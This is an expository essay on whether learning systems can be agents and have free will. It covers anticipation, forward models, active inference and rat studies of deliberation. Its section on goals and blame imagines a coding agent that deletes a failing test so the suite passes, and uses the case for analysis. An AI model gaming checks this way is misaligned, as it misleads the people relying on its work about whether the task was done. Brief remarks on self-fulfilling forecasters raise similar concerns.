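# Whether learning machines can be agents: anticipation, deliberation and free will

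## What is being asked: learning systems, agency and free will

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which programs acquire abilities from examples or from trial and error, without anyone writing out the rules. For a long time most of these programs did little more than recognise patterns, to sort photographs, read handwriting or transcribe speech. In the 2020s companies began to build systems on the same foundations that search the web, make purchases, write and run software, and work through long tasks with little supervision. Engineers call these systems agents, a word philosophers were already using for beings that act in pursuit of goals. Most people think that some of those beings, at least adult humans, also have free will.

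The first question is whether a system that has learned to recognise patterns becomes an agent once it uses its predictions to compare possible futures and choose among them. The second is whether such an agent could have free will. Few people asked the second question until recently. The philosopher Christian List (2025) points out in *Can AI systems have free will?* that much has been written about whether AI systems could be conscious or behave ethically, but very little about whether they could choose freely.

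### How a network learns

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. For example, a network that reads handwritten digits takes as input the brightness of each pixel in an image. It multiplies these values by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function (commonly one that turns every negative number into zero) and passes the new numbers to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. The last layer produces ten probabilities, one for each digit from 0 to 9, which are random if the weights are random.

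Training improves the weights in small steps. An engineer supplies an image together with the right answer, say 7. The program then computes the loss, L, a single number for how wrong the network was. A usual choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. If it gave 7 a probability of 0.2, the loss is about 1.61; at 0.9 it would be about 0.11. Calculus yields the slope of the loss for each weight w, that is, how fast L would rise if w rose a little, and the program moves every weight a short way downhill:

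new w = w − η × (∂L/∂w)

Here η is a small number that sets the length of the step. After many repetitions with many images, the network can usually identify digits in images that were not used in training. Nobody programmed in a description of a 7, and whatever in the network amounts to knowing what a 7 looks like is spread across the weights.

This is supervised learning: every example comes with a correct answer, and the error is the distance from it. Language models get most of their early training in nearly the same way, except that the text supplies its own answers. The network predicts the next word of a passage, and the word that actually stands there is the correct one. (Engineers often call this self-supervised learning.)

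Reinforcement learning uses no answer key. The system tries actions and receives rewards, such as a point for winning a game, and training adjusts the weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The adjustment often uses the same calculus, but the information comes from the results of the system's own actions. A digit reader's guess doesn't affect which image comes next, whereas a chess move changes the position the system faces on its next turn. The reward may arrive forty moves later, so training has to spread the credit over a series of actions. Training also doesn't require anyone to know the best move. AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind, learned chess and Go by playing against itself. In their working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), the computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton report its developers' view that its play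 improved as they removed human input.

Chai and Railton note that digit readers and image classifiers do not usually count as agents, because they only predict and categorise. Knowing whether a system was trained on rewards or by supervised learning is not enough to tell whether it is an agent. A system trained on rewards may have learned only which response is rewarded in which situation, with no representation of what would follow. And a network trained only to predict text can become the core of a system that acts.

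### From predicting text to acting

A language model takes a text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The program then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling. Suppose the text is a half-written reply to a landlord, and the model gives "accept" a probability of 0.7 and "decline" 0.2, with the rest spread over other tokens. In a thousand runs, about seven hundred replies will continue with "accept". The program adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one. It can also be set to always take the most probable token, and then the same text produces the same reply, apart from the effects of small numerical differences in the hardware's calculations. Even when the program samples, it ordinarily uses a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic procedure that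 turns a starting value into numbers that look random.

A model can work towards an answer in writing because each token it produces becomes part of its input. Asked for 17 times 24, it may write that 17 times 20 is 340 and 17 times 4 is 68, and then add the two. This intermediate text is called a chain of thought. Chai and Railton report that it improves performance significantly, and developers now train "reasoning models" to produce long chains before they answer. A chain of thought reads like deliberation, but experiments are needed to establish whether it determines what the system goes on to do or merely accompanies it.

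On its own, the model only produces text. An early chatbot replied to each message and then stopped. To build a system that acts, engineers put the model inside an ordinary computer program that gives it a task and a list of tools, such as a web search, a command line and a payment form. The model writes a line that names a tool and what to do with it. The program carries out the instruction and adds the result to the text. The model then continues from there, and may call another tool, write a new plan or produce a message that the task is done. A memory, sometimes just a file of notes, carries information over to later sessions.

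Chai and Railton give the example of a system buying a cinema ticket. It looks up showtimes and reviews, considers what it has learned about the user's tastes, and makes the purchase, without being told to take each step. Its weights usually stay fixed, so whatever it learns during the task is stored in its text and notes. Its final goal mostly comes from a human. On Chai and Railton's account, the freedom such systems have is over sub-goals and plans.

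### Goals, agency, freedom and blame

Suppose a system of this kind must repair some software until all its tests pass. One test keeps failing, and the system deletes it. People might describe this event in several ways, which commit them to very different claims.

The mildest claim is that the system behaved as if it wanted the tests to pass. This claim is about the system's behaviour and which descriptions help to predict it. Chess players likewise say that a program "wants" to keep its queen, and they don't need a theory of what goes on inside the program to say so.

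Calling the system an agent is a stronger claim. An agent pursues goals on the basis of how it represents the world, so the system must contain a representation of the failing test and something that functions as a goal, and these must have led to the deletion. Chai and Railton treat agency as a matter of degree. They list seven capacities: representing one's surroundings and the available behaviours, having goals, attaching expected values to those behaviours, selecting among them, planning, learning from the gap between expectation and outcome, and doing all this without outside control. A sponge larva that swims towards light and finds a place to settle on a reef has a little agency, unlike a grain of sand that a current carries along the larva's path. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room also has a little.

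Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) set a stricter standard for agency in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*. They count a bacterium as an agent because it keeps adjusting itself to its surroundings to survive. They deny that current AI systems are agents, because these systems pursue objectives that designers fixed in advance and do not adapt to new contexts by themselves. The objection about adaptation applies better to a plain chatbot than to a system that revises its plan after every tool result. The objection about goals is harder to dismiss, though it seems to concern whose goals they are more than whether the system has any.

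Attributing free will to the system adds the claim that deleting the test was up to it. Philosophers use the term "free will" in more than one way, but in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) it means a significant kind of control over one's actions. "Up to her" has two common readings: that the agent was able to do otherwise, and that she was the source of what she did. List's definition combines intentional agency with alternative possibilities and causal control. An agent can lack such control, as in the encyclopedia's example of a man whose agoraphobia makes it impossible for him even to choose to go outdoors. He has goals and presumably acts on them all day, but staying inside is not up to him.

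Lastly, someone might hold that the system is morally responsible and deserves blame. Formosa and colleagues mention a bear that steals food from campers. The bear acts on purpose, but nobody thinks it has done wrong, because on the usual view it cannot recognise moral requirements. Responsibility therefore requires some grasp of right and wrong as well as control. It also requires knowledge of the facts. A host who stirs poison into a guest's tea, with every reason to think it is sugar, acts freely but is not to blame. Most philosophers think that responsibility requires free will, and many define free will as whatever control responsibility requires, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science does. On such a definition, nobody can decide whether a machine has free will without a view about when blame is fair.

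Evidence for one of these claims is not equally strong evidence for the next. The deleted test is good evidence that we can predict what the system does by attributing goals to it, and some evidence that the system is an agent. It is almost no evidence that the system deserves blame. The obvious candidates for blame are still the developer who rewarded passing tests and the user who did not check the work.

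### Determinism and the three main views

The oldest worry about free will comes from determinism, the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time and the laws of nature together fix everything that follows. *Causal Determinism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a similar definition. If determinism is true, what a woman does this afternoon follows from the laws of nature and the state of the world before she was born, and she had no say over either.

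Physics has not settled whether determinism is true. Many take quantum mechanics to count against it, but the theory also has deterministic interpretations. And even if particles behave randomly, that might make no practical difference to how a brain or a computer chip works.

Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist even if determinism is true, so a compatibilist need not believe in determinism. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus defended a version in antiquity. He held that your actions are up to you when they result from your own choices, which depend on how you see your options, even though earlier causes fixed those choices. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, modern compatibilists hold that irresistible urges, coercion and brainwashing reduce or remove freedom, and that being caused to act is nothing like these.

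Libertarianism, in this debate, is the view that free will exists and requires some choices that nothing beforehand determines. It is unrelated to the political doctrine of the same name. Like many sceptics, libertarians accept incompatibilism, the view that free will and determinism exclude each other.

Free-will sceptics hold that nobody has the free will that moral responsibility requires. Older sceptics mostly argued from determinism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018), few now rely on it, and one leading position is that chance would rule out free will too, because nobody controls a choice that comes about by luck. Sceptics specifically deny "basic desert", the idea that a wrongdoer deserves blame just for having done the act, whatever good the blame might do. A sceptic can still ask someone to justify what she did, and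 can support locking up a dangerous person to protect others.

*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports the results of the PhilPapers Survey, conducted online in the autumn of 2020. Of the 7,685 philosophers invited, 1,785 (23%) completed it. On free will, 59.2% accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 18.8% libertarianism and 11.2% "no free will", while 11.4% gave some other response. The total exceeds 100% because respondents could endorse more than one view. The breakdown on the survey's page for the question, PhilPapers' *Free will*, shows about 4.6% as undecided and 2.5% as finding the question too unclear to answer.

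These figures are a rough guide. More than three-quarters of the philosophers did not complete the survey, and those outside the main English-speaking countries and Ireland got an invitation only if they had published in English. The question also did not mention machines. But if the majority is right, a computer program's running deterministically does not by itself rule out free will in the system it runs, and List uses the result to make this point.

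### The sleepwalker and the signature

A theory of free will has to account for why, in everyday life, we hold people to some of their actions and not others. List mentions both sleepwalkers and competent adults who sign contracts, and the two cases can be combined. A woman reads a rental contract, compares the rent with that of another flat, and signs. That night her neighbour gets up in his sleep, sits down at his desk and signs a copy of the same contract that is lying there. Both made skilled, coordinated movements with causes in a brain, and if determinism is true, it is true of both. A court would normally hold the woman to her signature but not the neighbour to his.

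So having a cause cannot be what separates the two signatures. List concludes that a useful notion of free will should preserve such distinctions, and that a standard no human could ever meet would be no use to a judge. Sceptics can reply that they also distinguish the signatures, since only the woman can give her reasons and answer for them, but deny that she would deserve blame, in the basic sense, if the contract were a wicked one. This reply seems right on this point, so the contrast does not refute scepticism, but any non-sceptical account of free will must at least distinguish the two signatures.

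It is hard to say what separates them, because the woman differs from her neighbour in many ways at once. She foresaw what the contract would commit her to and compared it with another course of action open to her. Her signature depended on the terms, since she would not have signed if the rent had been doubled. She was also awake. In a human life these things mostly occur together, so people seldom need to ask which of them matters. An artificial system can have some of them without the others. A language-model agent with authority to rent a flat might read the terms, compare the listings and decline if the rent doubled, but there would be little reason to think that it was awake in the sense that the woman was.

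The main positions differ over which of these features count. On one view, anticipation is enough for agency, so a system is an agent if its present behaviour depends on its own model's predictions about the future. On a more demanding view, an agent must represent several possible actions, evaluate them and choose by comparing them. List, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, ascribes free will to any system that we have good explanatory reasons to regard as an agent with alternatives and with control over what it does. Many compatibilists instead require self-governance, which means acting on motives that one endorses, or being able to act differently when the reasons differ. Libertarians hold that a choice is not free if something beforehand determined its outcome, however good the reasoning behind it. Others think that a machine cannot be an agent, let alone have free will, unless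 it is alive or conscious.

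## The view that anticipation turns pattern recognition into agency

In *The Nature of Explanation*, the British psychologist Craik (1943) based a theory of thought on the fact that an engineer can find out whether a bridge will carry a train without building the bridge. He divided the engineer's reasoning into three steps. She translates the outside process into words or numbers, derives other symbols from them, and translates the result back into steel or into a prediction she can check. A physical system can serve as a model if it works in the same way as the thing it stands for in the respects that matter at the time. Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers, looks nothing like a tide, but it adds up oscillations of different frequencies, and the sum closely follows the height of the water. Craik hypothesized that nervous systems do something similar with patterns of excitation.

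He credits machines with prediction, and mentions anti-aircraft predictors as well as Kelvin's tide predictor. But he says an organism carries a small-scale model of the outside world "and of its own possible actions", and the tide predictor has no model of its own actions. The organism can therefore try out alternatives, choose the best of them and react to situations before they arise.

In *Anticipatory Systems* (1985), the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen defined a system as anticipatory if it contains a predictive model of itself or its surroundings and changes its present state according to what the model predicts for a later time. A heating controller that starts the boiler at four because its model predicts frost at six meets this definition, while a thermostat that waits for the room to get cold does not. Rosen thought anticipation set living things apart and denied that organisms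 are machines, but his definition does not require a system to be alive.

For Craik and Rosen, the model's present output causes the behaviour, not the future itself. Martin Seligman, Peter Railton, Roy Baumeister and Chandra Sripada made the same point about people in *Navigating Into the Future or Driven by the Past* (2013). They argued that representations of possible futures guide behaviour, whereas much of twentieth-century psychology had explained it by past events, such as rewards or childhood conflicts. At their simplest, these representations are conditionals of the form "if I do X, then Y", together with an evaluation of Y. Seligman and his colleagues called the process prospection. They held that the past still matters, because people build the conditionals out of it. They also speculated that prospection could help explain what is free about free will.

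### Kinds of anticipation

Some behaviour that looks like foresight does not involve a model. In 2003 Martin Butz, Olivier Sigaud and Pierre Gérard proposed a taxonomy of four kinds of anticipatory behaviour, which Butz, Sigaud and colleagues returned to in *Anticipations, Brains, Individual and Social Behavior* (2007). A robot that carries parcels across a river, by a bridge or through a tunnel, can illustrate all four.

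If the designers made the robot slow down on wet cobbles, it would show implicit anticipation. It would behave as though it foresaw a skid, but it would contain only a rule linking wet ground to low speed, with no representation of skidding. In *The Role of Anticipation in Cognition*, Riegler gives a similar explanation of how some animals prepare for the future although nobody would credit them with a model of themselves. He traces this behaviour to the way their parts are organised.

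Payoff anticipation only requires the system to predict how well an action will turn out. The robot might store an estimate of how good each route has proved so far, called a cached value, and take the route with the higher value. Model-free reinforcement learning works like this. The robot has a value for the bridge but doesn't represent what will happen on the way there.

In sensory anticipation, predictions help the system perceive. The robot predicts its next camera image and attends more closely to the places where the real image differs. Lastly, in state anticipation, predicted future states shape the decision. The robot can get these predictions from a forward model, a part that predicts what would follow if the robot took a given action.

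Daniel Dennett arranged creatures on a similar ladder in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). Darwinian creatures are born with fixed behaviour, and those with the wrong behaviour die. Skinnerian creatures, named after the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, try various actions and repeat the ones that brought a reward, which works well unless the first mistake is fatal. Popperian creatures first test actions in an inner model, which, as the philosopher Karl Popper had remarked, lets our hypotheses die in our place. Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, improve their inner tests with tools from their culture, above all words. A robot that learns to avoid the bridge in the rain after arriving late is Skinnerian, and one that works this out beforehand is Popperian. Language models are hard to place on the ladder because they start with words, and only experiments on the networks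 can show whether they also test actions in an inner model.

Experiments on rats provide some evidence that cached values and forward models are different. In a design by Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla, a rat learns that one action brings one food and a second action brings another. The experimenters then make the rat averse to one of the foods without letting it perform either action. When the rat can perform the actions again, but neither brings food, it less often performs the one that used to bring the food it is now averse to. The cached value of that action should not have fallen, because the action has never led to anything bad, so the rat seems to represent which food the action leads to.

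Butz and Hoffmann (2002), in *Anticipations control behavior*, simulated several of Colwill and Rescorla's experiments with a program that learns a predictive model. They concluded that anticipation was crucial to reproducing the rats' behaviour and that model-free reinforcement learning could not do it. Such a simulation shows that a mechanism would be sufficient to produce the behaviour, but the rats' brains may use another one.

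### From recogniser to chooser

The argument that learned patterns can add up to an agent is easiest to follow through an example in which an engineer builds the delivery robot's program in stages.

She starts with a network that labels camera images with words such as "rain", "bridge" and "cyclist". It is the same kind of system as the digit reader, and neither predicts the future.

She then trains a network to predict the next image from the last few. This is self-supervised learning again, with the next image in place of the next word. Because every moment provides the correct answer to the previous prediction, the University of Tübingen's *Cognitive Modeling* infers that systems should learn to anticipate faster than they learn from rewards. To predict well, the network must learn regularities such as the link between dark clouds and wet streets, but it still only observes and does not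 act.

Next she gives the network both the scene and a possible action by the robot, such as a left turn, and the network predicts what would follow. Chrisley points to this step in *Some Foundational Issues Concerning Anticipatory Systems*, writing that a system can anticipate more easily if it models the relation between its own output, its environment and its future input.

This step is difficult because the forward model has to capture what follows from taking an action, as opposed to what usually accompanies it. Suppose dispatchers have sent robots through the tunnel only at rush hour, so the recorded tunnel trips are slow. A network that had learned only which things go together would predict a slow trip for any robot in the tunnel, but a robot that chooses the tunnel at ten in the morning will get through quickly. A robot can learn the difference by trying both routes at different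 hours, which is one reason to think that a system that acts has an advantage over one that only watches.

A predicted trip of thirty minutes is neither good nor bad until the engineer adds an evaluation, here that shorter trips are better. The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi, who called the mind an anticipatory device, emphasized this step in a 2005 paper. He distinguished a prediction from an expectation, which combines a prediction with a goal about the same event. Unlike a mere prediction, an expectation can lead to disappointment as well as turn out false.

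Finally the robot selects. It has a parcel to deliver on a wet morning, and its cached values are 10 minutes for the bridge and 14 for the tunnel. If it relied on them alone, it would set off for the bridge. But the forward model gives a 0.5 chance that rain will close the bridge, and then the trip would take 30 minutes. The expected time by the bridge is therefore

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 30 = 20 minutes

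while the tunnel still takes 14. The simulation reverses the choice. If the chance of closure is p, the bridge takes 10 + 20p minutes on average, so the tunnel is the better route whenever p is above 0.2.

A robot with separate cached values for wet and dry days could have learned to make the same choice after enough late deliveries. A forward model lets the robot make that choice without those late deliveries. It also lets the robot handle combinations it has never encountered, such as rain on the day of a marathon, as long as what it has learned about rain and marathons separately still applies when they occur together.

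Simulation can be simple. Butz and colleagues describe "preventive state anticipations", in which a system simulates only what it would do out of habit and changes course if the result looks bad. The robot would run the bridge trip through its forward model, predict that it would take 20 minutes, and look for an alternative. This takes little computation, far less than planning that examines many alternatives.

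The simulation also doesn't have to happen at the moment of choice. Some reinforcement learning programs use simulated actions to correct their stored estimates. Such a robot could simulate trips overnight, and the next wet morning it would take the tunnel without simulating anything. Butz and colleagues note that it is often hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a system looked ahead when it chose or relied on stored estimates. The tunnel trip is therefore weak evidence that the robot looked ahead just before it left.

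AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaZero, developed in roughly the same stages. Rovatsos, in *Anticipatory Artificial Intelligence*, describes how its developers first trained it to predict human experts' moves, using 30 million positions from games between them. It then improved by playing millions of games against itself. During a game, it uses what it learned about predicting moves to help choose its own, and it judges possible moves by the estimated quality of the positions that are likely to follow.

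The case for the view is that once the robot can select, nothing obvious is missing. It represents the world and has a goal, and together these explain why it took the tunnel. Each part is something a network can learn from data or an engineer can add in a line of code. Anyone who still denies that the robot is an agent has to explain what else an agent needs.

Anticipation could be enough for agency without being necessary for it, so the view allows for agents that do not anticipate. Rovatsos mentions researchers who built purely reactive systems and denied that intelligence requires explicit predictive models. And if a bacterium is an agent, as Formosa and colleagues hold, there are probably agents with no forward model.

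### Active inference

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience developed mainly by Karl Friston, addresses many of the same questions without a separate reward. According to the theory, a brain has a generative model, which *A tale of two densities* describes as a statistical model of how sensory observations come about. The brain tries to reduce the gap between what the model predicts and what the senses deliver. It can do this by revising the model, which is perception and learning, or by changing the world until the prediction comes true, which is action. The theory treats goals as a kind of prediction. For example, a person who expects to be warm but feels cold puts on a coat.

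When the choice concerns the future, the system compares policies, meaning possible courses of action, and favours the one with the lowest expected free energy, G. For a policy π, a common way to write it is:

G(π) = −E[ln Q(s | o, π) − ln Q(s | π)] − E[ln P(o | C)]

E stands for an average over the observations o and hidden states s that the system expects under the policy. A hidden state is something the system can't observe directly, such as whether the bridge will close. Q(s | π) is what the system believes about the hidden states if it follows the policy, before any new observation, and Q(s | o, π) is what it would believe afterwards. The first average is the information the system expects to gain, called epistemic value. P(o | C) is the probability of an observation under the system's preferences C, so preferred observations count as more probable. The average of its logarithm is called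 pragmatic value. Because of the minus signs, G is low for policies from which the system expects to learn a lot or get what it prefers. *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* (2026) uses the same two kinds of value to simulate planning in the brain.

The delivery robot shows how this can differ from ordinary planning. Suppose every minute of travel lowers ln P(o | C) by 0.1, and leave out a constant that is the same for both routes. The tunnel takes 14 minutes and teaches the robot nothing about the bridge, so its G is 1.4. The bridge takes 20 minutes on average, which contributes 2.0, but the trip also shows the robot whether the rain closes the bridge. Settling that fifty-fifty question subtracts ln 2, or about 0.69, so the bridge's G is about 1.31 and the robot takes it even though it is slower on average. If every minute counted for 0.2 instead, G would be 2.8 for the tunnel and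 about 3.31 for the bridge, and the robot would take the tunnel. An ordinary planner values information only as far as it helps to deliver parcels, but here information has a value of its own, so someone has to decide how many minutes it is worth.

An old objection is that a creature that tries to avoid surprises should sit in a dark, quiet room. The formula doesn't imply this, because a hungry animal in a dark room learns nothing and doesn't observe what it prefers. But this answer depends on C, the preferences. Evolution presumably supplied much of C in animals, and in a machine somebody has to write it in or let training produce it.

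*The Missing Reward* (Wen, 2025) argues that active inference could let AI agents learn from experience without people constantly designing rewards for them. *The Problem of Meaning* (2022) makes a larger claim, that minimising expected free energy could be an intrinsic norm for an artificial agent, so that information would mean something to the system itself as well as to its users. The paper also considers the objection that such a system might only be a model of autonomy, just as a model of intelligence may lack intelligence. A designer who writes down C has chosen the system's goal about as surely as one who writes down a reward. Active inference might reduce this work, but the formula doesn't make the goal the machine's own.

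People can also apply the theory too freely. *The two conceptions of Active Inference*, a forum post, distinguishes active inference as an architecture for intelligent systems from active inference as a theory of agency. An engineer can build a robot that calculates G, but a theorist can describe an organism as if it minimised G, whatever goes on inside it. Such a description alone is not evidence that the organism contains a forward model.

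### A forecaster that never acts

A weather-forecasting program is a good test of the claim that anticipation is enough for agency. It predicts the weather much better than any animal can, but hardly anyone would call it an agent.

A defender of the claim will answer that the program is not an anticipatory system, because its predictions make no difference to what it does. But the program prints a forecast, and what it prints depends on the prediction. If that counts as making a difference, Rosen's definition would cover almost any system that uses machine learning. The defender therefore has to require that the prediction concern something the system's behaviour can affect, and that it guide that behaviour.

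Chrisley adds that a system's anticipations must be part of that system. When a farmer reads the forecast and brings in the hay, the farmer is the one who acts on an expectation. If an engineer connects the forecasting program to a motor that closes greenhouse vents before a storm, the program and the motor together meet the tightened definition, although the program itself hasn't changed. On this view, it makes little sense to ask whether a predictor is an agent without asking what it is connected to. The same is true of a language model, which is one part of a larger program.

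Some forecasters are harder to classify. If a traffic service predicts a jam on the bridge, drivers who see the forecast take the tunnel and the jam doesn't happen. If its developers keep training the service on how its published forecasts turned out, it may learn to account for how drivers react, or it may start to favour forecasts that come true because drivers read them. In the second case, it would be using forecasts to select among futures, and that would be a form of action.

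The greenhouse example also raises an objection to the view. If a vent controller with a weather forecast is an agent, then agency requires little. Defenders can accept this, as Chai and Railton do when they allow a robot vacuum cleaner a little agency, but it would be much harder to accept that the greenhouse has free will.

### Whether text-trained models are passive

Giovanni Pezzulo, Thomas Parr, Paul Cisek, Andy Clark and Karl Friston raised a related objection to language models in an article circulated in 2023 and published in a journal in 2024. *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) reports the argument in order to answer it. The argument is that organisms learn their generative models through purposive interaction with their surroundings, and by predicting how those interactions will go. Their knowledge therefore rests on sensing and moving, which gives them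 a sense that things matter, and everything they learn later builds on that sense. Generative AI acquires its model in a fundamentally different way. A language model, for example, learns about dropped cups from written descriptions rather than by dropping them.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that the passivity is a matter of degree. A language model's outputs affect the world because people publish them, feed them into other software and carry out plans that a chatbot suggested. In this sense, each token written for a user is a tiny action. They thought that language models in 2023 mostly lacked any perception of these effects. Companies trained a new model about once a year, and the training data reflected little of what the previous model had caused.

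They compare a model in training to someone who learns about the world only by overhearing conversations, which switch every few minutes to different speakers in different years. The model's output also becomes part of its input, and nothing marks that output as its own. A person in that position could not tell her own actions from outside influences, and psychiatrists call a similar condition delusion of control. On this description, a language model lacks much of what a forward model needs.

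The authors expected developers, for commercial reasons, to close the feedback loop between a model's outputs and its later inputs. A model's published text might end up in its successor's training data, developers might use conversations with users for further training, or a model might learn continuously while in use. They treated web search as a minimal version of this loop, along with training in which a model's actions influence its reward.

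Tool-using agents do perceive the effects of their actions, at least during a task. When a coding agent runs a test, the error message appears in its input seconds later, and its next step depends on what its last step did. This doesn't show that such agents predict those effects beforehand. An agent might try things without foresight and respond to the error messages, much as a Skinnerian creature would.

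The objection fits a model that learned only from other people's text well, but it fits less well if developers have also trained the model on tasks where the reward depends on what its own tool calls achieve, because its weights then reflect the consequences of its actions. Kulveit and colleagues would point out that what happens after release still doesn't feed back into the weights, which is correct where the weights stay fixed.

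They also predict that a closed loop would lead models to change the world to match their predictions. They deduce this from the theory of active inference and offer no experiment to support it. In ordinary training on text, the model predicts passages that already exist, so it gains nothing by influencing the world. Their prediction seems more plausible for a system whose outputs help produce its later training data.

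Tools do not answer the part of the objection about whether anything matters to the machine. A failed test does not have the kind of consequences for a coding agent that hunger has for an animal. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2025), in *Shared Worlds, Shared Minds*, have since turned to physically and socially embedded AI. But someone who thinks anticipation is enough for agency can accept that nothing is at stake for the machine and say that an agent needs only a goal.

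### From anticipation to free will

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, goes further than anyone discussed so far. According to MIT's Poggio Lab, which interviewed him, he holds that intelligence is prediction, whatever material does the predicting, and that language models have real intelligence. His book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025) extends the idea to free will. In the chapter that appears online as Antikythera's *Many Worlds*, he says free will combines four things.

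His example is a young traveller who has to catch a plane home. The traveller can imagine what he would feel and do if he missed it by applying to himself the theory of mind that people use to understand one another. Randomness lets different scenarios come to mind. Instability in his brain, the "butterfly effect", lets a faint internal signal change the behaviour of his whole body, so he can act on a thought. Selection rules out the futures that appeal less to the self he has modelled, so he need not plan in detail for missing the plane, which would leave him stranded, anxious and broke.

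Agüera y Arcas calls a decision deliberative if the cutting off comes early, after long exploration, and a snap decision if it comes at the last moment. Both can be free, provided a competent self-model guided them. Reflexes are not free, and intoxication, delusions or a prison cell can impair a person's freedom. The account easily distinguishes the two signatures on the rental contract, because the woman pictured herself living with the terms and her sleepwalking neighbour presumably did not.

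Agüera y Arcas also answers Schopenhauer's remark that a person can do what he wills but cannot will what he wills. Someone who finds blue cheese disgusting can decide to try it with an open mind. If she likes it, her later preferences change, and she has helped shape what she will want. Critics will say that the decision to try it came from a character she did not choose. He concedes that nobody can decide to wake up as a different person, but thinks gradual revision is enough.

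His treatment of randomness is less convincing. He writes that experiments have shown quantum randomness to be real, with no hidden deterministic mechanism behind it, but deterministic interpretations of quantum mechanics remain open. His account doesn't seem to depend on this claim, however. He agrees that someone who let a coin decide whom to date would not be exercising free will. In his account, randomness adds variety to the scenarios a person imagines, and a pseudo-random number generator could do the same in a fully deterministic machine.

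The self-model is a much more important requirement. In Antikythera's *Other Minds*, another chapter of the book, Agüera y Arcas explains that AlphaGo can pursue a strategy over many moves without a self or a memory, given a clear view of how the game may branch. By his own criteria, AlphaGo then anticipates and selects but has no free will. The same is true of the delivery robot if its forward model covers only the bridge, the tunnel and the rain. An engineer could extend the model to include the robot's battery and its tendency to misread signs in bad weather, but it is hard to say how much she would have to add before the robot had a self-model in Agüera y Arcas's sense.

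## What deliberation adds to prediction

The greenhouse controller needs only one prediction, and never represents what would happen if it left the vents open. Deliberation requires evaluating several possible actions and choosing by comparing them, as the delivery robot did. A passenger on a bus with failing brakes may foresee the crash as clearly as the driver does, but only the driver can deliberate about how to steer the bus.

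### Rats at a fork

A rat at a fork in a maze sometimes pauses and turns its head towards one path and then the other before moving on. Psychologists in the 1930s named this behaviour vicarious trial and error because they thought the rat was trying out the paths in its head. It happens mostly when the choice is hard. According to *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?*, animals do it while they are still learning a maze, when the outcomes differ little, or after the rewards have changed. They no longer do it once a simple routine works, such as always turning left at a certain cue.

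A pause is weak evidence that an animal is comparing options, because it might hesitate without considering anything. Neuroscientists have therefore looked at the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation. It contains place cells, each of which fires mostly when the animal is in one spot. Once researchers know each cell's spot, they can infer from the firing of many cells which place the hippocampus represents at a given moment, which is usually the rat's actual location.

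Johnson and Redish (2007), in *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal*, recorded from hippocampal cells, which usually represent a rat's current location, as rats ran through mazes made of T-junctions. While a rat was deciding which way to turn, the location the cells represented moved ahead of it, first down one path and then down the other. These "sweeps" went ahead of the rat more often than behind it, which suggests that they represented where the rat might go rather than where it had just been. *The hippocampus and exploration* adds that the out-of-place firing was coordinated across the cells, so stray activity in a few of them is an unlikely explanation.

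Kay, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Constant Sub-second Cycling between Representations of Possible Futures in the Hippocampus*, found a faster and more regular pattern. They analysed 1,756 cells from twelve rats in a maze with a central arm that forked left and right. The rats had to alternate between the two sides without any cue. As a rat ran up the central arm, cells for the left side and cells for the right side could fire in turn, on successive cycles of theta, a brain rhythm of about eight cycles a second. Each possible future was therefore represented for about 125 milliseconds at a time.

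Random firing would also produce some runs of alternation, so Kay and colleagues shuffled the order of the cycles 10,000 times. Only about 0.3% of the shuffles contained as much alternation as the real data. Of the 141 periods in which the represented side switched over at least four cycles in a row, 93 were unlikely to be due to chance when tested individually. Individual cells skipped every other cycle more often when the rat was approaching the fork than when it was running back along the same arm. The alternation was common even while the rats ran at speed without moving their heads from side to side.

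These results are good evidence that a rat's brain represents more than one future before the rat commits to a path, but much weaker evidence that the rat chooses by comparing those futures. In Kay and colleagues' data, the represented side did not reliably predict which way the rat went. The rat might have been weighing the two sides, or it might already have settled on one while its hippocampus kept representing both. In *Neuronal signature of spatial decision-making during navigation by freely moving rats*, Gobbo, Mitchell-Heggs and colleagues (2022) found that activity in the last five seconds before a rat entered an arena did predict its destination. But activity that predicts a single destination may reflect a decision the rat has already made.

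Evaluation is also missing from the recordings. A place cell's firing indicates where a path leads, but not how good it would be to go there. The evaluation may happen elsewhere. *Skipping ahead* (Robinson and Brandon, 2021) reports that the prefrontal cortex also represents future paths on alternating theta cycles.

Some evidence connects the hippocampus to the choice itself. *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making* (Bett, Allison and colleagues, 2012) reports that rats with a damaged hippocampus chose less accurately in a task where the location of the reward kept changing. Undamaged rats looked back and forth more before they had found the reward than afterwards. But such damage removes everything the hippocampus does, including ordinary memory for places, so it can't show that the sweeps matter. *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error* (Pezzulo,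 Cartoni and colleagues, 2016) notes that the sweeps appear early in learning and soon disappear, as one would expect if they served deliberation and habit then took over.

*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) usefully distinguishes three claims that this evidence might support: that a system contains information about a possible future, that it constructs that information by computation, and that the information influences its choice. Each claim needs separate evidence. The rat recordings establish the first fairly well. To test the third, an experimenter would have to disturb the representation of one path, leave the other alone, and see whether the rat's choice changed as predicted.

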